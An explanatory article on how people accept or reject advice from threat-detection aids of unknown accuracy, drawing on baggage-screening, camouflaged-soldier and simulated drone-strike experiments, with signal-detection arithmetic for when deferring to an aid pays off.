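# Following Machine Advice of Unknown Accuracy in Threat Detection

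## How accepting and rejecting a machine's advice is measured

People who search for threats often get advice from a machine. Software may draw a red frame around part of a suitcase on an X-ray screen, or an identification system may label an approaching aircraft hostile, and a person then decides whether to accept the advice. Researchers call any such machine, from a simple detector to a large language model, a decision aid, or just an aid. Users often have no figure for how often the aid is right, even if they have been warned that it makes mistakes. Psychologists and human-factors engineers (who study how people work with equipment) have run experiments on these decisions since the early 1990s. They look for two opposite errors, following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, which are harder to count than one would expect.

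### One bag and one alarm

A screener at a subway entrance is looking at an X-ray image of a bag. Software has put a red rectangle around something long and thin, and a bar at the bottom of the screen reads "Danger". The screener has nine seconds to decide whether the object is a knife or part of an umbrella. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) simulated a checkpoint of this kind with 18 graduate students at Tsinghua University and told each of them how reliable the aid was. Without that figure, the screener would have only the image and the alarm to go on.

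A yes-or-no detection can end in four ways. An alarm over a real knife is a hit, and silence over a real knife is a miss. An alarm over an umbrella is a false alarm, and silence over an umbrella is a correct rejection. The same four words describe a person's answers. Zhou put a forbidden item in 30 of every 100 bags and set up aids of three reliabilities, with these expected results per 100 bags:

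| Aid's reliability | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Sensitivity (d') | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 9 | 21 | 49 | 1.05 | 50% |
| 80% | 24 | 6 | 14 | 56 | 1.68 | 63% |
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 7 | 63 | 2.56 | 79% |

Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", measures how well a person or an aid separates threats from non-threats. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes +1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The best aid in the table has 27 hits in 30 threats (90%) and 7 false alarms in 70 harmless bags (10%), so its d' is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, compared with 0 for pure guessing.

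The criterion is the amount of evidence a person or an aid needs before answering "threat". It determines how readily a detector goes off, which sensitivity does not measure. A common measure of the criterion is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], with higher values meaning that more evidence is needed. David Huegli compared explosives detectors for cabin baggage in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss security research centre. One detector caught 86% of explosives and went off for 20% of harmless bags, while another caught 60% and went off for 5%. Both have a d' of about 1.9, so they distinguish explosives from harmless bags about equally well. Their criteria differ, with c about −0.1 for the first and 0.7 for the second, and an engineer could make either perform like the other by moving its threshold.

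The screener needs to know how likely it is that an alarm is real. This probability is the positive predictive value, shown in the last column of the table, and it depends on the base rate, the share of bags that contain a threat. Zhou's base rate of 30% is far above that of any real checkpoint. At airports, according to CASRA, one or two images in a hundred contain explosives, including covert tests and the fictitious threats that software projects into real bags. If one bag in a hundred is dangerous, the 90% aid screening a thousand bags catches 9 of the 10 threats and also goes off for 99 of the 990 harmless bags, so 9 of its 108 alarms are real, about 8%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic medical example of a mammogram that catches 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. At a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of the women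 who test positive once have cancer, but physicians often mistakenly report the 80% instead. The same calculation applies to crews hunting sea mines.

An accuracy figure on its own can mislead as badly as giving no figure. If one bag in a hundred holds a threat, a machine that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

### Advice right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Responses to advice fall into four categories, depending on whether the advice was good or bad and whether the person accepted or rejected it. A person accepts advice when their final decision agrees with it and rejects it when their final decision goes against it.

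| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Justified acceptance | Underreliance |
| Advice wrong | Overreliance | Justified rejection |

Overreliance means following the aid when one's own judgment would have been better, and underreliance means rejecting the aid when following it would have been better. Older papers call these misuse and disuse, respectively.

An acceptance rate alone doesn't show how often a person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Suppose an aid is right on 80 images in 100, and two screeners each accept its advice 80 times. The first accepts all the right advice and rejects all the wrong advice, and so gets all 100 images right. The second accepts all the wrong advice and rejects 20 pieces of right advice, and so gets only 60 right.

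A more serious problem is that people can agree with a machine's advice without using it. Suppose a screener is right 75% of the time and an aid 90% of the time, each independently of the other. Both are right on 67.5% of images and both are wrong on 2.5%, so a screener who never saw the aid's advice would still appear to accept it on 70% of images. Von Felten and colleagues therefore hold that nobody can infer reliance from cases where a person's first judgment matches the advice.

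Both definitions above depend on what the person would have done alone, so a study needs that unaided judgment. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a two-step procedure: the participant answers, sees the advice, and may then change the answer. Without the first answer, an experimenter can mistake an error the person would have made anyway for overreliance. If the aid fails to flag a knife that the screener would have missed alone, the aid does no harm, yet ten of the 22 studies follow a scoring tradition that would count the miss as overreliance.

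When people give a first answer before seeing the advice, researchers count only the cases where the two disagree. The simplest measure is the *reversal rate*, the share of these cases in which the person switches to the aid's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula for this measure, which it calls the "switch fraction", and for two others that take account of who was right. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. A perfect judge of advice scores 1 on both. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that researchers use the "weight of advice" for answers on a sliding scale, which measures how far a person moves toward the aid's estimate.

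*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on material such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and hotel reviews. The aids were right 77% of the time, and people disagreed with them in about a third of cases. In those disagreements, people adopted the aid's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. People who seldom change their answers will reject most bad advice even if they can't tell it from good advice, so the 80% alone is weak evidence of good judgment. On these averages, the aid was right in about 62% of disagreements and people ended up right in about 52%, so they would have done better by always adopting the aid's answer.

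Berger and colleagues apply signal detection to the advice itself, counting the adoption of right advice as a hit and the adoption of wrong advice as a false alarm. The pooled rates (34% and 20%) give a d' of roughly 0.4, which indicates a weak ability to tell right advice from wrong, and a criterion of about 0.6, which indicates a bias toward rejecting advice. The two should be measured separately because an intervention can change one without changing the other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations help people use an aid that is right 75% of the time. Appropriate reliance, the share of advice that people handled correctly, rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants had become more willing to accept advice, and the increase did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. Because the aid was usually right,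 this general increase in acceptance raised the score.

The two-step procedure can itself change how people respond to advice, because they must answer before seeing it. Someone who has just pressed "safe" may defend that answer, whereas a screener who sees the bag and the alarm together has no earlier answer to defend. When the advice and image appear together, however, researchers have to compare whole blocks of aided and unaided trials. They can then tell whether the aid helped on average, but not which pieces of advice did harm.

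### Alarms and silence

An alarm and the absence of an alarm are both advice, but people may not treat them alike. Human-factors researchers call acting on an alarm *compliance*. They use *reliance* in a narrow sense for taking no action when there is no alarm, as when a screener passes a bag because the aid didn't flag it, although "overreliance" and "underreliance" cover both behaviors. False alarms give people reason to doubt the aid's alarms, and misses give them reason to doubt its silence. The aid's criterion, the threshold at which it raises an alarm, therefore determines which doubt its users have reason to form.

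An overall acceptance rate mixes the two, and when threats are rare it mostly reflects how often people agree with the aid when it gives no alarm. In the example of a thousand bags described earlier, ten of which contain threats, the aid gives no alarm for 892. A screener who cleared every bag without looking would agree with the aid 89% of the time and miss all ten threats.

Measuring compliance separately in Huegli's simulation showed that it followed the detector's predictive value, the share of its alarms that were real, and hardly responded to the number of threats the detector caught. About half the reluctant detector's alarms were real, and screeners acted on 48% of all its alarms. For the jumpy detector, 30% were real and screeners acted on 28%. A third setup switched the jumpy detector on for only a quarter of bags. Its predictive value was also 30%, with far fewer true and false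 alarms, and compliance was 32%. Low compliance with the jumpy detector meant that screeners dismissed about half of its true alarms on bare explosives, the hardest targets, an instance of what CASRA calls the cry-wolf effect. Screeners still complied more with true alarms than with false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random. For detectors with a predictive value below one half, CASRA recommends instructing screeners to send every bag that triggers an alarm to a second search.

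The best-known term in this field is *automation bias*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the *International AI Safety Report* as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People use the machine's output instead of searching for evidence and weighing it themselves. Researchers classify the resulting errors by what the machine did. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, such as by pulling aside a harmless bag or, in combat, firing on a friendly aircraft. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a threat because the aid did not flag it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence of both from aviation and monitoring tasks. They also describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

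Automation bias and overreliance overlap but are not the same. A screener who stops looking at images because the aid has never failed shows automation bias, even if all the advice that day is correct. A screener who studies an image carefully, hesitates, and then defers to a good aid that turns out to be wrong has simply had bad luck. Researchers cannot distinguish these two screeners from their final decisions alone, and many experiments record little else.

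### When following is the better bet

To work out whether the screener should give way when the aid disagrees, suppose the screener is right with probability *p* and the aid with probability *a*. Assume for now that their errors are independent, that each is as accurate on dangerous bags as on harmless ones, and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm.

There are only two possible answers, so if they disagree exactly one of them is right. The aid is right and the person wrong with probability a(1 − p). The person is right and the aid wrong with probability p(1 − a). The chance that the aid is the one to believe is therefore

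P(aid right, given disagreement) = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

Suppose the screener is right 75% of the time (p = 0.75). If the aid is right 90% of the time, the probability that only the aid is right is 0.225 and the probability that only the screener is right is 0.075, so the aid is right in three out of four disagreements. If the aid is right only half the time, the probabilities are 0.125 and 0.375, and it is right in one out of four. The right choice therefore depends on the aid's accuracy, which the screener doesn't know, even when the image, the alarm and the screener's skill are the same. The tipping point is a = p, so the screener should follow the aid only when it is more accurate than they are.

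That rule holds even when the person's and the machine's errors are correlated, as they often are because both tend to get the same hard images wrong. If the errors were independent, the two kinds of disagreement would occur with frequencies a(1 − p) and p(1 − a), which differ by a − p. The true frequencies also differ by a − p, however the errors are correlated. Correlation therefore changes how often the two disagree and what share of the disagreements each gets right, but not which of them is right more often.

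Base rates and the consequences of errors are a bigger problem for the formula. It averages over two kinds of disagreement, one where the aid sounds an alarm over a bag the screener thinks is clean, and one where it stays silent over a bag the screener finds suspicious. If one bag in a hundred holds a threat, the 90% aid is still right in three out of four disagreements overall, but when it sounds an alarm over a bag that the 75% screener has judged clean, the chance of a real threat is only about 3%. If a miss and a needless search were equally bad, the screener should ignore the alarm. But a missed bomb is far worse, and opening the bag is the better choice once a miss is more than 33 times as bad as a needless search.

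The same arithmetic shows how one habit can produce both underreliance and overreliance. Berger and colleagues compute a team's accuracy by adding the cases where person and aid are both right, the cases where the person rightly rejects the aid's advice, and the cases where the person rightly switches to it. They found that people switched to right advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time. At those rates, the 75% screener underrelies on the 90% aid, getting 81% of images right, which is better than working alone but nine points worse than always following the aid. With the coin-flip aid, the same switching rates amount to overreliance, because accuracy falls to 72%, below what the screener achieves alone.

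Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, base their definitions on this kind of comparison. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the aid's answer when the two disagree. A person over-relies or under-relies by choosing it more or less often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. They object to scoring each case in hindsight. A screener who always follows the 90% accurate aid will give up a correct answer for wrong advice on 7.5% of images, and the grid counts each of these as over-reliance, even though a person who knew only the two accuracies could not have done better. The grid also gives full weight to cases where the advice is about as good as the person's own answer and the choice makes little difference. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) adds a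 separate row for these cases.

The objection is a good one, but hindsight scoring does record which errors got through, and a commander or an airport has to deal with the consequences. The two ways of counting measure different things. Hidden accuracy is mainly a problem for the one that Guo and colleagues care about, because people can hardly set their reliance to the right level without knowing the aid's accuracy. Reliance that rises and falls with the aid's real accuracy, relative to the user's own, is called calibrated reliance.

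### The best a team could do

Following the better judge every time wastes whatever the other one knows. Suppose instead that the person and the aid each report a graded impression of how threatening a bag looks, and that someone adds the two, weighting each in proportion to its d'. If their errors are independent, threats and non-threats then lie d₁² + d₂² apart on the combined scale, while the noise has a standard deviation of √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the first by the second gives the ceiling:

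best team d' = √(d₁² + d₂²)

An unbiased screener who is right 75% of the time has a d' of 1.35. Combined with the 90% aid, which has a d' of 2.56, the best possible team reaches 2.90, or about 93% correct when threats and harmless bags are equally common. If the aid gives only a yes or no, without showing how strong its evidence is, the maximum drops to about 91%. A weaker screener can therefore improve only slightly on a strong aid's accuracy, but can reduce it by much more.

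Spoiling, in which a person and an aid together do worse than the aid alone, is common. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) had people search baggage images for knives with a 93%-reliable aid, then compared their results with several statistical models of teamwork. The closest match was the least efficient model, in which the person defers to the aid with a probability of 50%. A screener who is right 75% of the time alone would reach 84% that way, nine points below the aid. Changing how common the knives were, or when the advice appeared relative to the image, made little difference. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found teams similarly poor with an aid whose d' was 3, and much less efficient than pairs of people working together. Even Zhou's participants, who knew their aid was 90% reliable, fell to a d'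 of 1.87 when it issued graded warnings instead of a plain "Danger" or "Safe", well below the aid's own 2.56. That group had only six people, so the result needs repeating.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* attributes the shortfall to disuse. Disuse probably explains most of it, but a team can also score low because the person defers to the aid about the right amount on the wrong images, and the score alone is not enough to tell these two causes apart.

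### What "not told" covers

Experimenters hide an aid's accuracy from people in different ways. Some give no information about the aid, some warn only that it is imperfect, and others describe it in terms such as "highly reliable" or "state of the art". All of these count as hidden accuracy because none gives a number, but they may have different effects.

A user who does not know *a* can use its expected value in the formula. Suppose our 75% screener thinks the aid is equally likely to be 90% accurate or 50% accurate. Its expected accuracy is then 70%, which gives it a 44% chance of being right in a disagreement, so the screener should keep their own answer. If a supervisor then praises the aid, the screener may come to think 90% three times as likely as 50%. The expected accuracy rises to 80% and the chance to 57%, so the screener should now accept the aid's answer, even though its actual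 accuracy has not changed.

Any of the three conditions can include outcome feedback. Some experimenters tell participants after each decision whether they, or the aid, were right, and in a yes-or-no task participants can work out one from the other. A participant who keeps count will soon distinguish an aid that is right 90% of the time from one that is right half the time, since the expected tallies after twenty images are 18 and 10. Distinguishing 80% from 70% is harder, because the expected tallies are 16 and 14 and each typically varies by about two by chance.

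Even without feedback, people can learn something about a machine's accuracy from how often it disagrees with them. The screener who is 75% accurate should disagree with the 90% accurate aid on 30% of images and with the aid that guesses at random on 50%, so frequent disagreement with a competent person is a sign that the machine is inaccurate. People can use this sign only if they know their own accuracy. Screeners at working checkpoints get partial feedback, because a search of the bag exposes a false alarm, but a weapon that both the aid and the screener miss may never be found. They therefore learn about the aid's false alarms but hardly anything about its misses, which they have to judge by what they expected of the machine before they started using it.

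## Finding camouflaged soldiers: what people expect of an aid and when they follow it

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) asked people to express that expectation as a number. Their report for the US Army Research Laboratory, *A Framework of Automation Use*, describes experiments in which college students searched photographs of Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, for a camouflaged soldier. Each student saw about 200 slides, each for about three quarters of a second. About half the slides showed one soldier, sometimes easy to spot and sometimes not, and the rest showed only terrain.

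The students had an aid called the "contrast detector". The experimenters described it as a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. It showed the word "present" and a red circle if a soldier was probably there, and the word "absent" and a green circle if not.

### Fourteen errors in 200 slides

In a 1999 experiment, half of the students were told that they would see the contrast detector's answer to each slide before giving their own. The other half were told that they would see the previous participant's answer instead. The instructions warned both groups that their aid was not perfect. Before using it, the students estimated how many errors it would make in the coming 200 slides.

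On average, the students expected 14.19 errors from the machine and 46.17 from the person, or accuracies of about 93% and 77%. Guessing would produce about 100 errors. They knew only that the aid made mistakes, so the difference of 32 errors came from their own ideas about machines and people.

An expectation like that is enough to determine whether someone should defer in a disagreement. Suppose a student believes that she gets 80% of slides right alone, and expects a machine to get 93% right and another person 77%. By the formula from the previous section, the machine has a 77% chance of being right when she disagrees with it, and the person has a 46% chance. Given these expectations, she should defer to the machine but not to the person, even if the two are equally accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues note that researchers in 1973 had found people pessimistic about automation, so this optimism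 may be specific to a particular period or kind of machine.

An aid can easily make more errors than the students expected. One that is right 90% of the time makes about 20 errors in 200 slides, and one that is right 75% of the time makes about 50. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies of how students at Cameron University responded to such errors, using the same kind of slides. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Researchers call this combination of expecting near-perfection and then losing trust the *perfect automation schema*, and they credit the idea to a 2002 paper by Dzindolet's group.

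Explaining why the aid might err prevented the loss of trust. Students who heard the explanation trusted the aid and relied on it more than students who heard none, even when the aid did not warrant it.

That side effect makes sense, because this kind of explanation covers why an aid makes errors but not how often. Suppose a student knows that a contrast detector can register a tree's shadow as a person. When the word "present" appears over an empty hillside, she can attribute the error to a tree and keep trusting the aid. She still doesn't know whether trees cause errors on one slide in twenty or one in three, and she has become more forgiving of good and bad aids alike. An instructor who explains a detector's weaknesses to soldiers without saying how often they matter could easily have the same effect on them.

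The errors people notice are a poor sample too. A student can tell that the aid is wrong when it reports "absent" and she can plainly see a soldier, but not when she has missed the soldier as well. So without outcome feedback, the mistakes she remembers at the end of a session are mostly the aid's rather than her own, and mostly on slides that looked easy to her.

### Twice as many errors when the aid was wrong

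*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, by Dzindolet and four colleagues, reports another Fort Sill experiment, in which students did get an accuracy figure. Ninety-one students judged 226 slides, either alone or with a contrast detector that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The detector's answer appeared first, and the students then had unlimited time to give their own. The experimenters told them that a false alarm was as serious as a miss. According to the Army report, the students knew how accurate their detector was and learned it early on, so the results concern people who had been told its accuracy, though only once.

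Students erred with a probability of 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. They were more likely to err when it was wrong, whatever its overall accuracy. The experimenters called the first kind of error misuse and the second disuse. They concluded that people who see a machine's answer before giving their own are more prone to misuse, and attributed this to automation bias.

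The experimenters calculated these figures from how confident the students said they were after each answer, not from a simple count of errors. The figures measure how well each student separated slides with a soldier from slides without one. A figure of 0.27 means, roughly, that given one random slide of each kind, the student would rank the pair the wrong way round 27 times in 100.

A student who ignored the detector would err equally often on both sets of slides, provided that the detector's mistakes did not fall on the harder ones. The gap therefore shows that the advice influenced people. But "misuse" implies that it influenced them too much, and judging that requires knowing how they would have done alone.

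If the students would have erred on 20% of slides without a detector, wrong advice raised their errors by seven points and right advice lowered them by seven. Since even the worst detector was right more often than wrong, the students gained from having it. If they would have erred on only 14%, wrong advice nearly doubled their errors, right advice barely changed them, and the students would have done better alone than with the 60% detector. Some of the 91 students worked without a detector, so the experiment included the needed comparison, but Dzindolet and colleagues draw their conclusion in the Army report without it.

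A detector that is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to display "present" over a soldier as over bare terrain. When it displays "present", an ideal user therefore gives the same answer unless her own impression of the slide favors "absent" by more than nine to one. A student who is right 80% of the time alone seldom has an impression that strong, so she usually does best to follow the detector, even though she then repeats most of its mistakes. The table gives the ideal user's error rates, assuming that her errors and the detector's are independent and that half the slides contain a soldier.

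| Detector's accuracy | Ideal user's errors when the detector is right | Ideal user's errors when it is wrong | Ideal user's errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 27% | 19% |
| 75% | 7% | 43% | 16% |
| 90% | 2% | 68% | 8% |

The first row nearly matches the result the experimenters called misuse, though the comparison is loose because the 80% is an assumption and the published figures come from confidence ratings. Still, the direction is clear enough. People who made full use of a 90% detector would show a much wider gap than 0.27 against 0.13, and would count as far worse misusers by the experimenters' measure.

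The small effect of accuracy does look like a failure. In the table, the ideal user's error rate under wrong advice rises from 27% to 68% as the detector improves, but Dzindolet and colleagues found no sign that their students relied more on the better detectors. If the students relied on all the detectors equally, their reliance was about right in one group and too low in another. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that announcing the detector's accuracy once at the start may not have been enough, and that repeated information about it might have had an effect.

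Other evidence from the period was mixed. The Army report cites two studies in which people relied more on automation when it was more reliable. It also cites a 1993 flight simulation in which people monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. When the system's accuracy held steady, they overrelied on it whether it was right 87.5% or 56.25% of the time. They monitored it better when its accuracy went up and down every ten minutes.

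### People move toward the aid, but too little

Later experimenters have mostly compared people directly with an ideal user, and they tend to find that people rely on the aid too little. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 93% of the time, which happens to be the accuracy the Fort Sill students had expected, and compared the results with seven statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions. The participants did worse than an ideal combination.

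*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested a likely reason, which is that people adjust their criterion in the same direction as the ideal user, but not far enough. A person lowers her criterion when the aid displays "present", so that weaker evidence is enough for her to answer "present" too, and raises it when the aid displays "absent".

How far is enough depends on the aid and on the person. For an aid with accuracy *a* that is equally good on both kinds of slide, and a person with sensitivity d', the ideal shift away from a neutral criterion is

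ideal shift = ln[a / (1 − a)] / d'

where ln is the natural logarithm and the shift is in the same units as d'. The student who is right 80% of the time alone has a d' of 1.68. With the 60% detector she should move her criterion by 0.24, and with the 90% detector by 1.31, more than five times as far. If her task becomes harder and her d' drops to 1, the 90% detector calls for a shift of 2.20.

Someone who always shifts by about the same modest amount will therefore do well with a poor aid but waste much of a good one. She will waste even more when the task is hard, which is when she most needs help. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested this prediction with 127 people, who did a detection task of varying difficulty with and without an aid. The result is in the subtitle: "As diagnostic aids become more useful, operators use them less efficiently".

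A popular rule of thumb, drawn from earlier reviews, is that aids begin to interfere with performance when they are right less than about 70% of the time. In *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, a study of people looking for vehicles on a battlefield, Monfort (2017) points out that this figure is an average over very different studies and says it should be examined before anyone applies it to target search. In principle there is no such threshold. The ideal user in the table gains something even from the 60% detector, cutting her errors from 20% to 19%. If real people do worse with such an aid than without it, the loss comes from how they use it, and they can hardly use it well if they don't know its accuracy is 60%.

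### Whose answers count for payment

In a second set of Fort Sill studies from 1999, the experimenters reversed the order. Students looked at each slide, answered, and rated their confidence before they saw the contrast detector's answer. They could not then change their own. After all 200 slides, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Every student then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count toward a reward. The experimenters would draw ten of the slides at random and pay 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer.

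Most students chose their own decisions over the detector's, including 81% of those who had just learned that the detector's record was far better than theirs. In a similar experiment by Moes and three colleagues, which Dzindolet and colleagues also report, 67% rejected an aid that had made half as many errors as they had. Both groups had seen the totals, so they were not guessing at the machine's accuracy.

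This choice cost little, however. Suppose a student had made 40 errors in 200 slides and the detector had made 20. Over ten slides, she could expect to earn $4.00 from her own answers and $4.50 from the detector's. Choosing her own answers would lose her about 50 cents, which a little pride would outweigh.

The experimenters asked for written reasons, which included more than distrust. In one of the studies, 23% wrote that they did not trust the aid as much as they trusted themselves. Among students whose record was about equal to the aid's, 71% wrote that they would not earn more by relying on it. They were right, which explains why they saw no reason to switch, but not why they preferred their own judgment in the first place. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect an illusion of control, the feeling that a result is safer under one's own control.

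Others appealed to fairness or to a duty to rely on oneself. One student felt that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do". When the aid was another person, 24 students (44%) gave this reason, but only nine (17%) did when it was the contrast detector. Perhaps relying on a fellow student's work seems worse than relying on a computer's. Too few students gave this reason about the machine for it to account for most of the refusals. It also has little to do with looking for soldiers, since a sentry has no reason to reject a detector's help as unearned.

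The researchers concluded from the two sets of studies that the order of advice and answer was decisive. In their view, advice given before the answer led to misuse, while advice given after it removed the automation bias and left disuse. But the two sets differ in more than order. In the first, the experimenters scored the answers participants gave on each slide with the advice in view. In the second, they scored a single decision about money, which participants made after the slides were over, having never had the chance to act on the advice. The table above also casts doubt on whether the first set contained much misuse.

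A fair test would give two groups the same advice, one before their first answer and the other after it, and compare their final answers. The knife-search experiment described earlier came closer to this, and the timing of the advice made little difference.

People's preference for their own answers could also change. In a follow-up from 2000, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce told students about the detector's superior performance after each slide, at the end, or both, and fewer of them then refused the aid. In the earlier study, four out of five people had still preferred their own answers after being given a single total at the end.

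### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

In Dzindolet and colleagues' general account, whether a person relies on an aid depends on the difference between how accurate they think the aid is and how accurate they think they are. They call this difference the aid's *perceived utility*. On this account, improving the aid doesn't affect reliance unless the user comes to see it as more accurate than themselves.

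People who have not yet used an aid tend to overrate it, as the expected 14 errors show. They also tend to overrate themselves. The evidence cited for this second bias comes from general findings in social psychology, such as that people exaggerate their share of a group's work and underestimate how long tasks will take them. Overreliance results if people overrate the aid more than themselves, and underreliance if they overrate themselves more.

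The idea came partly from a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant that Lee and Moray used in the early 1990s. People ran the plant for two hours a day over three days and could operate each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation. How much they used the automation depended on how good they thought it was compared with themselves. They rarely changed their minds within a session, even after a subsystem had failed.

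The comparison only partly explains the Fort Sill results. It fits the 23% who said they trusted themselves more. It doesn't fit the rest of the 81% very well, because those students had the true totals for both sides and still chose the worse record. The researchers therefore added the illusion of control, the sense of duty, automation bias and effort as separate influences. Effort includes the idea that people try less hard when a machine seems to share responsibility for the result.

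The account includes so many opposing influences that it can explain nearly any outcome after the fact. It even supports conflicting predictions about the effect of higher stakes. The authors reason that soldiers in combat, whose lives are at risk, will make the effort to decide for themselves, so disuse may be the greater danger there. They mention Gulf War soldiers who said in interviews that they had turned off their automated systems. Yet they also predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced the disuse they saw among the students they tested.

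The comparison between trust in an aid and confidence in oneself has held up better than the rest. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports three experiments in which people managed a warehouse or identified hostile ships and could choose whether to use automation. They used it more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Trust alone predicts use less well. Patton's review of earlier literature found that people's reported trust and their actual use of an aid are not strongly correlated, although many researchers treat one as a measure of the other. This is a reason to be careful with the 2003 studies, which used trust as their main explanation. A student may well lose trust in a detector and still follow its advice on a slide where she saw nothing.

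Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found what one would expect from the comparison. Forty-one students looked for enemy targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. Some used an aid called the "Super Contrast Detector", which the experimenters described as highly advanced, with superior test scores. Others used the "Contrast Detector", described as obsolete, with inferior scores. The two aids performed identically. With each piece of advice, the screen also showed the aid's confidence that a target was present (75%, 50% or 25%), and targets were in fact present at those rates.

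The description made a significant difference to how often students reported a target only when the images were poor and students could rely less on their own eyes. On those images, at a confidence of 75%, students with the "expert" aid reported a target on 20.3 images out of 24, compared with 17.8 for those with the "novice" aid. At 50%, they reported 15.7 and 12.8. A confidence of 50% meant that a target was as likely to be absent as present, but students who believed they had the better aid still reported one about two times in three. As a result, they raised more false alarms (on 68% of the empty images, compared with 58% for the "novice" aid).

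## Deciding on simulated drone strikes with random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played drone operators who had to tell enemies from civilians. They answered before seeing advice from a robot, and in most disagreements they switched to the robot's answer, although its advice was random. The Fort Sill researchers had concluded the opposite, that people who answer before seeing a machine's advice tend to stick with their own answers.

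### Twelve targets

Each of the 12 trials began with eight gray aerial photographs of buildings, shown one at a time for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a check mark, meaning enemy fighters, and four carried a tilde (~), meaning civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

The participant answered "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). The robot then gave its own answer. It contradicted the participant in six of the 12 trials, regardless of whether the participant was right, in an order the experimenters had fixed beforehand. The participant answered and rated their confidence a second time, heard the robot's reaction, and chose to fire a missile or withdraw. Participants did not learn which answers were correct.

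To get participants to take the game seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike leaves. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so a player could not keep everyone safe by never firing. The robot said it was programmed to process this kind of image but could make mistakes, and told participants that the final decisions were theirs.

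In Experiment 1, about half of the participants sat across from a life-sized humanoid robot and the rest saw it projected on a screen. Experiment 2 took place online with three animated robots.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
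| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The falls in accuracy, of 18 and 24 points, apply only to trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer, so accuracy hardly changed. Each kind made up half of the trials, so over all trials accuracy fell only about half as far:

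- Experiment 1: (72.1 + 53.8) / 2 ≈ 63%, a fall of 9 points
- Experiment 2: (65.0 + 41.3) / 2 ≈ 53%, a fall of 12 points

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's announcement of the results, describes them imprecisely. It reports that about 70% of first choices and about 50% of final choices were right, without making clear that the second figure excludes some trials. It also reports that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the experimenters counted two-thirds of disagreements, and the same person could change their mind in some disagreements and not in others.

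When the robot disagreed with them, the students in Experiment 1 were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, then in every 100 disagreements, 72 first answers were right and 28 were wrong. According to the published percentages, the students reversed 58 of these answers and ended up with 54 right ones, so they must have given up about 38 of the right answers (53%) and 20 of the wrong ones (72%).

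The students told good advice from bad about as well as the people in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, with a signal detection d' of about 0.5 compared with 0.4. But they were much more willing to accept advice, with a criterion of about −0.3 compared with 0.6.

The figures for Experiment 2 are less consistent. The same calculation implies that people gave up 70% of their right answers and 62% of their wrong ones, yet Holbrook and colleagues report that participants in both experiments were more inclined to reverse wrong answers. If people had reversed both equally often, about 45% of their final answers would have been right, and reversing wrong answers more often would have raised that figure. Unless the robot happened to disagree on the easier trials, the true fall in accuracy in Experiment 2 was probably 20 points or less.

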